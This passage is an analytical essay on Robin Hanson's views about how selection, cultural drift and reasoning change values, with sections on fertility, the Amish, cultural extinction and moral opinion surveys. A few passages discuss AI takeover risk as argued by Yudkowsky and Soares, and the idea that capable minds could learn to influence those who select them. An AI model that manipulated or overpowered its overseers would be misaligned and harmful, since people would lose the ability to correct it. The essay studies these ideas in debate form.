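If the weather strikes every gambling household at once, 1,000 of them become 56 after ten good generations and ten bad ones, while 1,000 careful households become about 6,700. If each gambling household has its own separate luck instead, their expected number is about 16 million. The gamblers' average is the same in both cases, but selection favours a different goal. Hanson mentions risks that are correlated across descendants and the question of how much weight to give descendants at different times,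 but he calls these details. They matter for predicting what the descendants would be like, because some would be reckless and others very cautious.

Population size may also be the wrong measure of whose values will shape the distant future. The bacteria in people's guts vastly outnumber people, but people control far more of the world. Similarly, creatures that mostly copy themselves could become the most numerous while others, who care mostly about holding territory, own nearly everything. The owners' values could then matter more than those of the majority.

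### Values for show

*More On Evolved Values* revises the prediction. Hanson still thinks it makes sense for some part of an agent's mind to know that the agent just wants more long-term evolutionary impact. But the agent may also have what he calls a press secretary, a part of the mind that mainly manages how the agent appears to others. He thinks the conscious mind is roughly this. An agent that openly said it wanted only to outbreed everyone would have trouble making friends.

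Hanson argues that openly declaring values helps people find allies. Treating something as sacred shows which group a person feels bound to. Agents who seek different allies need to declare different values, so selection should preserve some variety in declared values. Hanson concludes that evolved values would probably seem closer to today's human values than he had realised.

This is reassuring only to the extent that declared values guide behaviour. A saver might praise the harvest festival to win her neighbours' help, then stay at home whenever she thought nobody would notice. Hanson points out that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less it can depart from its declared values without looking like a hypocrite. If the neighbours noticed every absence, she would have to go every year, and it would be hard to say what "not really valuing" the festival meant. Close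 monitoring could therefore make declared values matter a lot, but the argument gives no reason to expect those values to be compassion or a love of beauty. Any conspicuous loyalty might serve the same purpose, including some that people today would find silly or cruel.

### The dream time

People in rich countries have few children, which may seem odd if selection is so powerful. Hanson offered an explanation in a 2009 essay that called the present a "dream time". *Dreamtime Drift* quotes the essay's claim that modern lives are "far more dominated by consequential delusions" than the lives of distant ancestors or descendants. By delusions, Hanson means non-adaptive values as well as false beliefs. Rich people can act on such values and still live long and happily because they have a large buffer of wealth. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* reproduces an extract in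 which Hanson imagines descendants shaking their heads at people who took far less than full advantage of the chances to reproduce that their wealth gave them.

Hanson thinks selection pressure persists because some groups still grow much faster than the rest. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community with large families. Two or three centuries of low birth rates are too short a period to refute him, because a small group can take longer than that to become a majority. It will become one only if enough of its children stay in the group.

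The *Introduction* to Hanson's book *The Age of Em* gives a more general reason to think the dream time will end. Physics limits innovation and growth. Even growth of 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply an economy by about 10⁴³. Once growth slows, a population that can still multiply will catch up with its resources, and incomes will fall back towards subsistence. Mistakes will then have serious consequences again. Hanson adds that vast distances in space will split civilisation into many local cultures. He allows that a universe-spanning government could prevent all this if it regulated strongly enough.

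Incomes fall in this story only if some people want enough children, and pass on that desire reliably enough, to use up what others leave. Selection would favour such people, but since the story depends on them, the dream time explains why Hanson's prediction does not fit the present without being independent evidence for it. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he faults his younger self for paying little attention to how values might change during the dream time, or to how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

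### Fast change without AI

In 2023 Hanson made a separate argument that descendants' values will differ from ours, without predicting how. He assumes that human culture is very plastic and that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. He also assumes that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps soon enough that people alive today will meet them and be weaker than they are. AI researchers call a system "unaligned" if its goals differ from its makers' goals. Hanson says human descendants would have been unaligned by default even if nobody had ever built an AI.

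In *How Plastic Are Values?*, Hanson cites experiments, described in a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which people received electric shocks after watching somebody else take them calmly. They reported less stress and had lower, steadier heart rates, and their bodies stopped reacting to the shocks as a threat. Hanson concludes from these and similar findings that preferences are surprisingly plastic, though not completely so. He finds this comforting, because future people could learn to like whatever their world requires. But findings about pleasure and pain do not show how far ultimate values can move, since somebody who learns to take a shock calmly may still care about the same things as before.

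History is better evidence on that point. The *Introduction* describes foragers who had norms against bragging and open dominance, and farmers who accepted war, class distinctions and strict discipline for children. Hanson expects descendants to differ from people today as much as people today differ from their ancestors, and he credits most of the change to adaptation to new situations and little to moral progress. But he also thinks rich societies have partly returned to forager values, as wealth relieved the pressures that made people behave like farmers. If so, old values can return when the conditions that favored them return, and faster economic change might make values shift back and forth more quickly without moving them further from those of the past.

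The predicted speed-up is based mostly on a pattern in past economic growth. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Each era contained seven to ten doublings. If growth became fifty times faster, the economy would double about every 110 days. In ten years at that pace it would double 33 times, more than in all three eras together, and end up more than eight billion times as large. Hanson admits that such forecasts rest on a few data points and poorly understood regularities, and that the trend cannot go on forever. Growth has jumped only twice since foraging began. The link between growth and values is even looser, because nobody can measure changes in values the way economists measure growth.

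A smaller speed-up would give people longer to adjust but would not remove the problem. If values changed five times as fast as they do now, someone who lived to eighty would see as much change as now takes about four centuries.

Several of Hanson's critics accept that human values will change and still expect AI to be worse. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases three debates Hanson held on the subject. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that AI could have any values at all but people could not, perhaps because they are a particular kind of biological creature. She thought that a core of human values, such as experiencing happiness, had changed little beneath the surface. Hanson replied that the ancients did not care much about happiness by modern standards. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China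 in 2000 BC, which he attributed to specific features of biological humans.

Every culture anthropologists have studied consisted of people with human brains. The record can therefore show that culture moves values a long way within the range those brains allow, but not how much wider the range would be without them. This supports Grace's worry about AI, but it is less reassuring about human descendants in the very long run, who may not keep their biology. Hanson told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that even a world containing only digital copies of human minds would evolve to be strange, with no obvious limit. He also expected some version of laughter, love and law to survive in any case, because he thinks they serve functions. This is a different kind of reassurance from Grace's, and it doesn't extend to things people value that have no function.

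### AIs as descendants

In his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as friendship, music, law and liberty, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on. He therefore considers an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange a huge mistake in evolutionary terms.

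Hanson compares this fear to a campaign to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed. Before anyone lives in space, everyone's descendants could go there, so evolution gives people no general reason to side with Earth. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, that exception may cover a great many people. Parents whose hopes rest on their children and grandchildren might reasonably expect their lineage to lose, because it cannot easily move into software.

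Hanson's argument depends heavily on the word "descendants", which he applies to any AI that inherits enough of what shapes our behaviour. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) attacks this use of the word. The instinct to favour one's descendants evolved mostly among creatures whose descendants shared their DNA, and we cannot assume that the same evolutionary reasons apply to anything that carries on some of our culture. Fitness is also relative to rivals, and an AI that learned from everybody's writing would carry on a little of everyone's culture, which gives no particular person's culture an edge. A reader of *More On Evolved Values* asked what exactly people want to see reproduced, since nobody would be happy with a million children who were mindless frogs. An AI could likewise meet Hanson's definition whether or not we should be glad to have it as a descendant.

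### Whether the case against AI proves too much

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful. They compare this to natural selection, which gave people a taste for sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. In Hanson's paraphrase, they claim that such an AI would kill everyone in pursuit of most of the things it could want. They also argue that happy minds, or minds that embody value in any way, are so rare that training is unlikely to produce them.

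Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that these arguments "prove way too much" because they would apply equally to any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed. He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger, changed "them". If nobody can predict what "they" will want, and they will be far more powerful than us, the same reasoning implies that they will kill us too and that we ought to prevent all such descendants from existing.

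Hanson says that some people he talked to accepted his summary but thought AI was different because it might change faster. He replied that human culture should also change fairly fast, and that he saw little reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures involved live through. *The Age of Em* describes a future in which digital minds typically run a thousand times faster than human ones, in an economy that doubles every month or so. To such a mind, each doubling would seem to take more than eighty years, which is slower than the growth people are used to now. But a human living alongside this economy would experience each doubling in about a month. This was one reason Aaronson cared about pace. He thought people could accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different, whereas a sudden takeover would leave them little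 chance to influence whatever replaced them.

The comparison also requires that human descendants and AIs change in similar ways. Hanson sees little difference in how pliable their desires are, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat culture as minor next to DNA. If they are right about DNA, human descendants start with a great deal in common with living people and keep it for as long as they keep human brains, so the argument against AI would not carry over to them. If Hanson is right about culture, an AI that learned from human writing starts with much of it too. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also responded to Hanson's charge that people fear AIs more than they fear future humans without good reason.)

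Hanson also doubts three of the book's other claims. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that past training is some evidence of later wants, and that people may go on influencing AIs for a long time by reacting to what they do. On the second point, the commenter Falk Lieder argued that a taste for sucralose was predictable, because a limited mind needs a quick way to detect food, and anything new that resembles food closely enough will trigger it. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, answered that this does not work for poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection in advance. Lieder's account explains simple cases like sucralose better than it explains Grunewald's examples, but people would most want to foresee cases like Grunewald's in a powerful AI.

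A third commenter addressed continuing influence by quoting the philosopher Maarten Boudry on dogs. Selection acts on dogs too, but most have become meek and friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce. Boudry thinks AI is still domesticated in this sense, since people choose which systems to develop and release. Hanson's 2021 argument implies that dogs with minds as general as ours would eventually learn to please breeders in order to have puppies, and might also learn to influence how breeders choose.

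## Hanson's later argument that selection on shared norms has weakened

Hanson's 2021 prediction assumed that our descendants would go through a great deal of selection. He now thinks that selection has almost stopped acting on some of people's most important values, and that this endangers civilisation. He told the blogger Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that he reached this view while trying to explain falling birth rates. About half a dozen cultural trends seemed responsible, and he was puzzled that they all pushed in the same direction. His explanation is that humanity has broken cultural evolution, the process he considers the main reason people have done so much better than other animals.

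### What one household can try

If one household on an island builds a new plough and gets a bigger harvest, the neighbours will copy it by next spring. A household can't test a new marriage age this way, because the result depends on when everyone else marries. Suppose everyone on the island marries at twenty and one family thinks thirty would be better. When their daughter turns thirty, she may find no single men left, and the neighbours may have stopped inviting the family to anything. Her bad luck shows very little about how people would fare if everyone married at thirty. Finding that out would require a second island where everyone did, and it might take sixty years before anyone could count the grandchildren.

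In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson distinguishes between habits that individuals can vary alone and norms that a whole culture enforces. He thinks the habits are doing very well, with technology and business practices improving at record rates. But he argues that enforced norms improve only when many cultures with different norms compete and the worse ones disappear. He compares these norms to the features that all members of a species must share to mate, which cannot evolve within the species.

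Some norms bind nearly everyone, not just a company or a town. Hanson's example is the ban on paying for organs, which every country except Iran has. Other countries might copy Iran if its results were spectacular, but people elsewhere can't test the idea themselves.

Copying can improve a skill such as making arrows without any competition between cultures, because people can see whose arrows fly straight. According to *Maladaptive Culture*, when people can't tell which habits made somebody successful, they tend to copy that person wholesale, and the result depends on whom they count as successful. Even this would do little harm if norms stayed the same and still suited the world, since earlier selection had already tested them. Hanson worries because norms are changing quickly while hardly anything tests the changes. (He also thinks reasoning guides few of them, because it evolved after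 culture did.)

Companies are Hanson's main evidence that groups struggle to fix their own cultures. Bosses can fire almost anyone and could make a fortune by fixing their company's culture. Yet in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a 2024 interview, Hanson said that company cultures usually get worse, and that industries improve mostly because good firms replace bad ones. The host, who had run two turnarounds, guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed. In one of his, only 10 of the original 110 employees lasted a year.

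Hanson also says that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones, and that more of today's life descends from small, fragmented habitats, such as rivers and coral reefs, than from large ones. When Ivan asked how big the difference between habitats is, Hanson said only that it was substantial. The difference between industries could also arise because stiffer competition makes each small firm try harder.

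### The four parameters since 1700

Hanson pictures the world's cultures as a cloud of points, and the norms that let a culture grow as a region that keeps moving. The cloud can follow the region only if some points are already near where it is heading, and if those points multiply while the others die out. Whether this happens depends on four parameters, and he thinks all four have worsened over the past three centuries.

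| Parameter | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, with a thousand or so people each | One or two hundred nations, whose elites share one culture |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease often finish off a failing village | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates take centuries to matter |
| Rate of environmental change | The world economy doubles about every thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty years |
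| Rate of internal change | People try to live as their parents did | Activists and youth movements set out to change norms |

A simple model shows how the four combine. Let V be the variance between cultures in some norm, such as the usual age at marriage, and let s be how steeply a culture's growth falls as it moves away from the best age. In each generation, selection moves the average towards the best age by V × s times the gap between them. Suppose the best age moves away by k per generation, and internal changes push the average a further b in the wrong direction. The gap then settles at

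gap = (k + b) / (V × s)

If k and b double while V and S halve, a one-year gap becomes an eight-year gap. If only one culture is left, V is zero, so nothing closes the gap and it widens forever.

Internal change need not be harmful in this model. If thousands of separate villages change their customs at random, most of the changes may be bad, but they add to V and give selection more to act on. If everyone on Earth makes the same change at once, V stays the same and all of the change goes into b. Hanson's complaint about activists therefore depends heavily on his claim that the world has become a monoculture.

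That claim is hard to measure. When Ivan pressed him, Hanson said that people who love different foods, festivals or films still live in much the same way, so these differences hardly affect which of them have descendants. He counts left and right as a real division, but two cultures, or even ten, are far fewer than hundreds of thousands. He also relies on his own surveys for his claim that the young win at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old.

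Galor, Klemp and Wainstock's 2026 working paper, also called *Cultural Evolution*, starts from a problem like Hanson's. Migration and economic upheaval leave people with inherited traits that no longer suit their surroundings. In their theory, though, culture changes not only through selection but also because parents adapt what they pass on and societies borrow from each other. They report that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more culturally diverse today, despite pressures to converge. Their measures include folklore and music, which Hanson would call shallow, but also variation in norms and values.

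Hanson uses the term "cultural drift" for what happens when the parameters are bad. On The Jim Rutt Show, he defined it as change that comes neither from selection nor from a programme that selection built in long ago, such as a tendency to behave differently in crowds. Some of this change is predictable, so the term covers more than random drift. *Our Big Oops* suggests that people are slipping back towards tendencies that culture once restrained, including laziness, selfishness and living for the present.

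### How fast cultures used to replace each other

In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson investigated whether selection between groups could be strong enough to matter. Using evidence on New Guinea clans, much of it from ethnographers' records, they estimated what share died out in each 25-year generation. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they estimated 18% for the Mae Enga, one of their strongest cases. The rates for different peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10%. Typically, a clan died out when it lost a war and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. Massacres were rare.

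These rates imply a rough limit on how fast a norm can spread through the extinction of clans without it. Suppose that 1% of clans have a norm that makes them impossible to wipe out, that surviving clans with and without the norm split equally often to fill the empty land, and that new clans always keep their parent clan's norm. At the median rate of extinction, the norm would reach half of all clans in about 25 generations, or 630 years. At 10% it would take about 1,090 years, at the highest rate about 300, and at the lowest about 7,100. If the norm only halved a clan's risk of extinction, it would take about 1,200 years at the median rate.

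Selection at this speed could just about have kept up with a world that changed over a thousand years. It would be far too slow for one that changes every twenty years, even if the old wars and famines came back. Hanson similarly concedes in *Our Big Oops* that even breaking the world into small, insular cultures, or reviving poverty, war and disease, might not be enough.

Turchin adds that New Guinea's clans often died out, but its cultures did not. When one Mae Enga clan disappeared, the beliefs about marriage that all Mae Enga shared survived in the other clans. Clan extinction could therefore select only among norms that differed between clans. The same applies to the peasant villages of 1700. If neighbouring villages shared a religion and most of their rules about property and marriage, there were far fewer than hundreds of thousands of cultures in the sense relevant to Hanson's argument,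 and selection on their deepest norms was already weak.

A reader of *Maladaptive Culture* objected that its argument relies on group selection, which is not always strong. The usual reason is that people who move between groups blur the differences between them. This matters less for norms than for genes. A defeated Mae Enga family that joins another clan brings its genes but may soon follow the new clan's rules, and this conformity can keep the two clans distinct. In a simulation reported in *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, stronger selection steadily raised the number of cultural traits each person had when groups were isolated, but only up to a point when neighbouring groups could mix. This gives Hanson some support, though the simulation measured how much people know, not how good their norms are.

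Norms can also spread without any group dying, when people copy the traits of successful groups or move to join them (*Cultural group selection and human cooperation*). Both can happen within a generation, but they are most reliable when success is obvious. *Cultural Evolution 2* gives the example of industrialisation, which other societies had to copy to keep up because its advantage was enormous, and doubts that moderately useful ideas would spread the same way. A marriage norm whose benefits appear two generations later would be even harder to recognise as useful.

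Copying therefore weakens Hanson's argument about norms with large, visible effects but has little effect on his argument about other norms. He accepts that people still copy the world's elites, but argues that the signs of status they use to decide whom to copy have started drifting too.

### Low birth rates and what causes them

Hanson calls falling fertility the strongest sign that norms have gone wrong. The reader who raised group selection thought this an odd choice, because economics seems to explain the decline. Women can now earn as much as men, children bring in less money than they used to, and fewer of them die. The reader added that Japan's birth rate did not fall just because the Japanese were imitating the West.

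In *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, Hanson blames falling fertility on changing norms about school, work, marriage, housing, gender roles and how parents treat children. His older post *The Insular Fertile Future* gives a reason to doubt a purely economic explanation. He says there that fertility tracks a society's wealth more closely than individuals' wealth, and that the mass media spread the relevant norms.

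Both explanations could be right, since a rise in women's wages might have changed the norms. An economic cause would not make low fertility adaptive. If wages changed and no culture adjusted well enough to keep its numbers up, then conditions moved too fast for culture to follow, as Hanson argues. The cause matters more for predicting future fertility, because if wages and the cost of children explain most of the fall, groups that now have large families may stop having them once they face the same costs.

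Hanson expects population decline to stop innovation. If the number of researchers halves every fifty years, all future research will add up to what today's researchers could do in 72 years. He relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a follow-up to the interview, Ivan calls this the weakest part of the argument. He cites the cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think that universities and other institutions have made progress depend less on sheer numbers. Hanson replies that Boyd is probably unaware of the relevant economics. He also allows that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts it will arrive in time. Ivan thinks he is too pessimistic about that.

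### Four hundred thousand Amish

Hanson's two predictions are compatible because weak selection still has effects if it lasts long enough. Norms drift while selection against maladaptive ones is weak. If they drift towards small families, the culture shrinks, and people with different norms eventually replace it. His candidates for the replacement are the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), whose numbers he says double about every twenty years.

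Hanson puts the Amish at 400,000. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, a doubling every sixteen years. At the slower rate of one doubling every twenty years, they would have passed 400,000 in about 2023, so his numbers are plausible. Growing at that slower rate from 400,000, they would number only 12.8 million after a century and would reach 8 billion after 14.3 doublings, or about 286 years.

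They could outnumber everyone else sooner if the rest of humanity were shrinking. If it halved every fifty years, the two groups would be equal, with roughly 470 million people each, in about 204 years, which is close to the "couple centuries" Hanson mentions.

He compares the Amish to the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire by doubling about every twenty years for three centuries. Astral Codex Ten's review of *The Rise of Christianity* gives about 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and 40 million in 400, or one doubling every 23.5 years. Their history shows that a small group can grow this quickly for this long. But Christians were eager to convert their neighbours, and births alone probably could not have sustained such growth when so many children died. The Amish grow through births, so their future depends much more on whether their children stay Amish.

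Arenberg and co-authors made this point in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). Parents pass on high fertility only imperfectly, so the way of life of large families will not necessarily take over. To show how much this matters, the table gives the time a group of 400,000 would need to reach 8 billion if a generation lasts 28 years, every child grows up to marry, and nobody joins from outside.

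| Children per couple | 88% stay | 70% stay | 50% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 286 years | 374 years | 684 years |
| 4 | 491 years | 824 years | Never |
| 3 | 999 years | About 5,700 years | Never |

With six children per couple and 88% of them staying, the Amish population doubles every twenty years, as Hanson says. If couples had four children and half of them left, the population would stay at 400,000 while people kept joining the outside world. Most people might eventually have Amish ancestors without holding Amish values. Something similar has happened before. Ivan mentions estimates that about a tenth of Americans descend from the Mayflower Puritans, another insular group with large families.

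Hanson conceded in *The Insular Fertile Future* that many young people leave such groups, and that it isn't obvious the groups can keep growing. He expects the eventual winners to be groups that are both highly fertile and good at keeping their young away from the dominant culture. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his forecast less specific, because nobody knows which groups those will be or whether they exist yet. Selection would favour staying in the group as well as having children, but only if some groups manage to pass on both.

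Another critic wondered why any of this is a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace a culture that has stopped reproducing, selection is working as it should. Hanson answered that people value things about their own culture, and that Romans who liked theirs had good reason to prevent its fall. He told Ivan that he would most hate to lose open intellectual inquiry. His complaint is about what would be lost in getting selection going again, and he isn't claiming that cultural evolution would stop or that humans would die out.

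### Why the winners would drift too

Hanson expects the Amish or the Haredim to change once they become dominant. They would develop more technology and trade over longer distances, and their cultures would merge as they grew rich. Selection would then weaken again, their norms would drift, and another small group with high fertility would replace them.

Size alone would force some of these changes. Half a million Amish can buy farmland from outsiders and sell them furniture, but several billion could not, because there would be too little land and too few outsiders. They would have to find new ways to live, and the rules that had kept them apart might not survive. But the pressure to change would start long before they were a majority, so it could also stop them from ever becoming one.

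In *Civs Rot*, Hanson looks for the same cycle in history. Great civilisations tend to begin poor, divided and stable, become rich, unified and growing, then decline while still rich and unified, and end up poor and divided again. He infers that wealth and unity damage culture, while poverty and division heal it. But historians notice civilisations at their peaks, and whatever follows an exceptional peak is likely to be worse even if wealth does no damage. A commenter pointed to models of predators and prey, in which populations repeatedly boom and crash even though the underlying rates stay constant. The historical pattern is therefore consistent with Hanson's account but gives little reason to prefer it to these other explanations.

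Hanson sees no easy way out of the cycle. Ivan found problems with some of the obvious remedies. If governments paid people to form unusual communities, the children would probably join the dominant culture unless the communities were very insular, in which case most people would call them cults. National laws allow few local experiments with marriage or parenting. Attempts by governments to make their cultures more adaptive recall Social Darwinism, the early twentieth-century movement. AI workers might bring back competition, since Hanson expects their wages to fall to subsistence, but he thinks they would add to selection on culture only if free to develop their own cultures.

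Hanson keeps to this view in his latest posts. In *Directed Culture Trials* (October 2026), he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, from the month before, he contrasts the present with an ancient world that respected tradition and distrusted most change.

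The cycle could still end without a deliberate remedy if the effects of selection accumulate from one round to the next. A group that prevailed by keeping its young away from rich outsiders might not stay fertile once it is rich itself. If a few of its branches did, they would outgrow the others during the next decline, and their descendants would start the following round better able to resist drift. The reader who defended the economic explanation also expected biological evolution, over a thousand years or so, to favour people who want children regardless of their culture. A rich and unified civilisation of such people might never shrink, and it would look much like the future Hanson predicted in 2021.

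## How much past change in values came from reasoning

The tenth generation of islanders could not tell from their own feelings how saving became widespread, but a historian with good records could do better, because selection, reasoning and chance tend to leave different evidence.

Selection, reasoning and chance leave different signs when they change values. When selection works through births or conquest, people with the new values multiply or push out everyone else. Few individuals change their minds, and the new values can spread even if they make life worse. When reasoning is responsible, people change their minds within their own lifetimes, positions with better arguments spread the most, and some people accept a loss for the sake of their new view. When chance is responsible, similar societies end up with different values, or the outcome depends heavily on a few people. All these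 signs can mislead. For example, someone who changes her mind may only be copying a richer neighbour, which is also a form of selection.

Surveys can at least show whether living people changed their minds. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) used 283 variables from the US General Social Survey for 1972 to 2018 and separated change between birth cohorts from change within them. If Americans born in 1950 gave different answers in 2010 than in 1980, birth rates can't be the reason. For most of history there are no surveys, so the evidence is much rougher.

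### Farmers, foragers and cassava

The spread of farming is probably the clearest case of a change that nobody argued for. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers but got more food from the same land. If a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers, the farmers can be shorter, hungrier and sicker and still outnumber the foragers ten to one when the two groups fight over the next valley. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

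Values changed when people took up farming. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whose work Cofnas (2020) relies on in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, reports that no known group of nomadic foragers lets one grown man give another direct orders. Farming societies accepted kings and often believed that the gods had appointed them. Cofnas thinks the cause was probably size, because thousands of people can't keep an eye on everybody the way a band of a few dozen can. He cites a study of six historical empires by Turchin and Gavrilets, in which every tenfold increase in population came with another level of hierarchy. Large, well-organised societies then destroyed or absorbed their neighbours, so the foragers' belief in equality declined without anyone having to refute it.

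The historian Ian Morris extends this pattern to the present in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy largely determines which values succeed in it. Foragers dislike rank but tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept kings, masters and the authority of husbands. People who live on fossil fuels favour political and sexual equality and tolerate very little violence.

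The farming part of this theory is well supported. Egypt, China and Mexico all came to treat their rulers as gods or nearly so, which is unlikely to be chance, especially since Mexico had no contact with the other two. But classical Athens was also a farming society, and its male citizens governed themselves as equals while owning slaves. The evidence for the industrial part is weaker, because industry began in one country and spread together with European power and ideas. We don't know what values people would have today if another society had industrialised first. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher whom Cofnas discusses, thinks today's global culture is fairly liberal partly by accident.

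Morris's pattern also doesn't show how values changed. Acceptance of chiefs may have spread among farmers partly because those who rejected chiefs died, and partly because some farmers reasoned that irrigation needs somebody in charge.

Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives a well-known example of people doing something useful without understanding why. Many varieties of cassava, a root crop, can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the small amounts of cyanide that remain can do harm over many years. A clever cook who tried skipping the tedious steps would notice nothing wrong and would teach her daughters the quicker way. The Portuguese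 took cassava to Africa without the method, and centuries later some African communities still suffered from chronic cyanide poisoning.

Careful copying worked better here than an individual's reasoning would have. But the example is about means, because the cook always wanted to feed her family safely and lacked a fact about cyanide. It bears on values only by analogy, for norms whose effects are as slow and hard to trace as the poison's, which might well include a rule about marriage.

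Hanson argues more broadly that human reasoning evolved after culture did, and that people use it mostly to justify choices they have already made. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar claim about moral judgment in 2001, arguing that a gut reaction usually comes first and the reasons come afterwards. Hanson's view doesn't contradict his own use of reasoning, because he reasons about how well cultural evolution is working and leaves open which norms are best.

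Yet Haidt's claim is about how a person reaches a judgment, and the question here is why a population's judgments change over decades. If nine judgments in ten come from gut reactions that stay the same, and arguments occasionally change the tenth, arguments could account for most of the change.

### Which opinions gain ground

In 2019, Strimling, Vartanova, Jansson and Eriksson tested their mathematical model of opinion change against more than 40 years of US polling on 74 moral issues, as Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes. Positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness gained ground, and those with stronger support gained it faster.

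To find out which arguments support which position, the researchers asked participants a question, such as whether murderers should face the death penalty. Participants ticked the arguments on a list that justified their answer, then the arguments that someone on the other side would use. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, tested whether the scores depended on who was answering, using 568 Americans and 98 questions. Men and women gave almost the same scores, as did old and young, and liberals and conservatives, which suggests that liberals were not just crediting their own side with all the fairness.

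The theory assumes that nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, while loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, half of each group favours allowing some practice, and fairness mostly favours allowing it. Each year, everyone hears a random person give one argument for their own view. A liberal opponent who hears a supporter has a 10% chance of switching, and a liberal supporter who hears an opponent has a 5% chance. Conservatives who hear the opposing view have a 10% chance of switching, whichever side they are on.

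In the first year, 25 liberals come to support the practice and 12 or 13 turn against it. Among conservatives, 25 switch in each direction, so their overall support stays the same. The next year there are slightly more supporters, so conservatives hear from them slightly more often. Conservatives start to follow the liberals, even though the arguments on the two sides appeal to them equally. The whole population keeps moving in one direction without any change in wealth, technology or the arguments.

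Strimling called the connection in the polling data "very clear", according to the university. The later paper *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 issues in surveys from 94 societies. It found a correlation of 0.63 between a position's advantage in arguments and its change in popularity, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Opinions also moved faster in societies whose people relied more on harm and fairness.

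That is a strong result for such a simple theory, but many of the 33 issues overlap. For example, three are about abortion and two are about homosexuality, which fits the theory especially well. Without the two on homosexuality, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.53. The theory also clearly failed on some issues. Arguments about harm and fairness strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration made people worry about its social and economic effects. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, even though arguments about harm are against it.

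Forecasts are a harder test, because researchers can't adjust a theory to fit results that don't exist yet. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions before the next American survey came out. They got the direction right for 68% of 60 items, compared with 60% for a forecast that extended past trends. Their predictions explained only 13% of the variation in how much opinion changed. When they left out 14 items connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, the figures rose to 76% and 39%, but they chose to exclude those items after seeing the data. The pandemic had also cut the survey's response rate from 60% to 17%, which made the test less reliable for every method.

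Their method did better over a longer period. Starting from opinion in 2010, it missed the 2018 results by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. This test was easier in one respect, because participants rated the arguments years after 2010, when a successful campaign might already have made its arguments more familiar.

In an experiment reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results.

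Birth rates can't explain changes this fast. In the surveys from around the world, the ratio of people who thought homosexuality could be justified to people who thought it couldn't rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade. For births alone to cause this, families who accepted homosexuality would have to grow almost 7% a year faster than the rest, a difference nearly twice the growth rate of the Amish. Most of the change must have come from people changing their minds or from children disagreeing with their parents.

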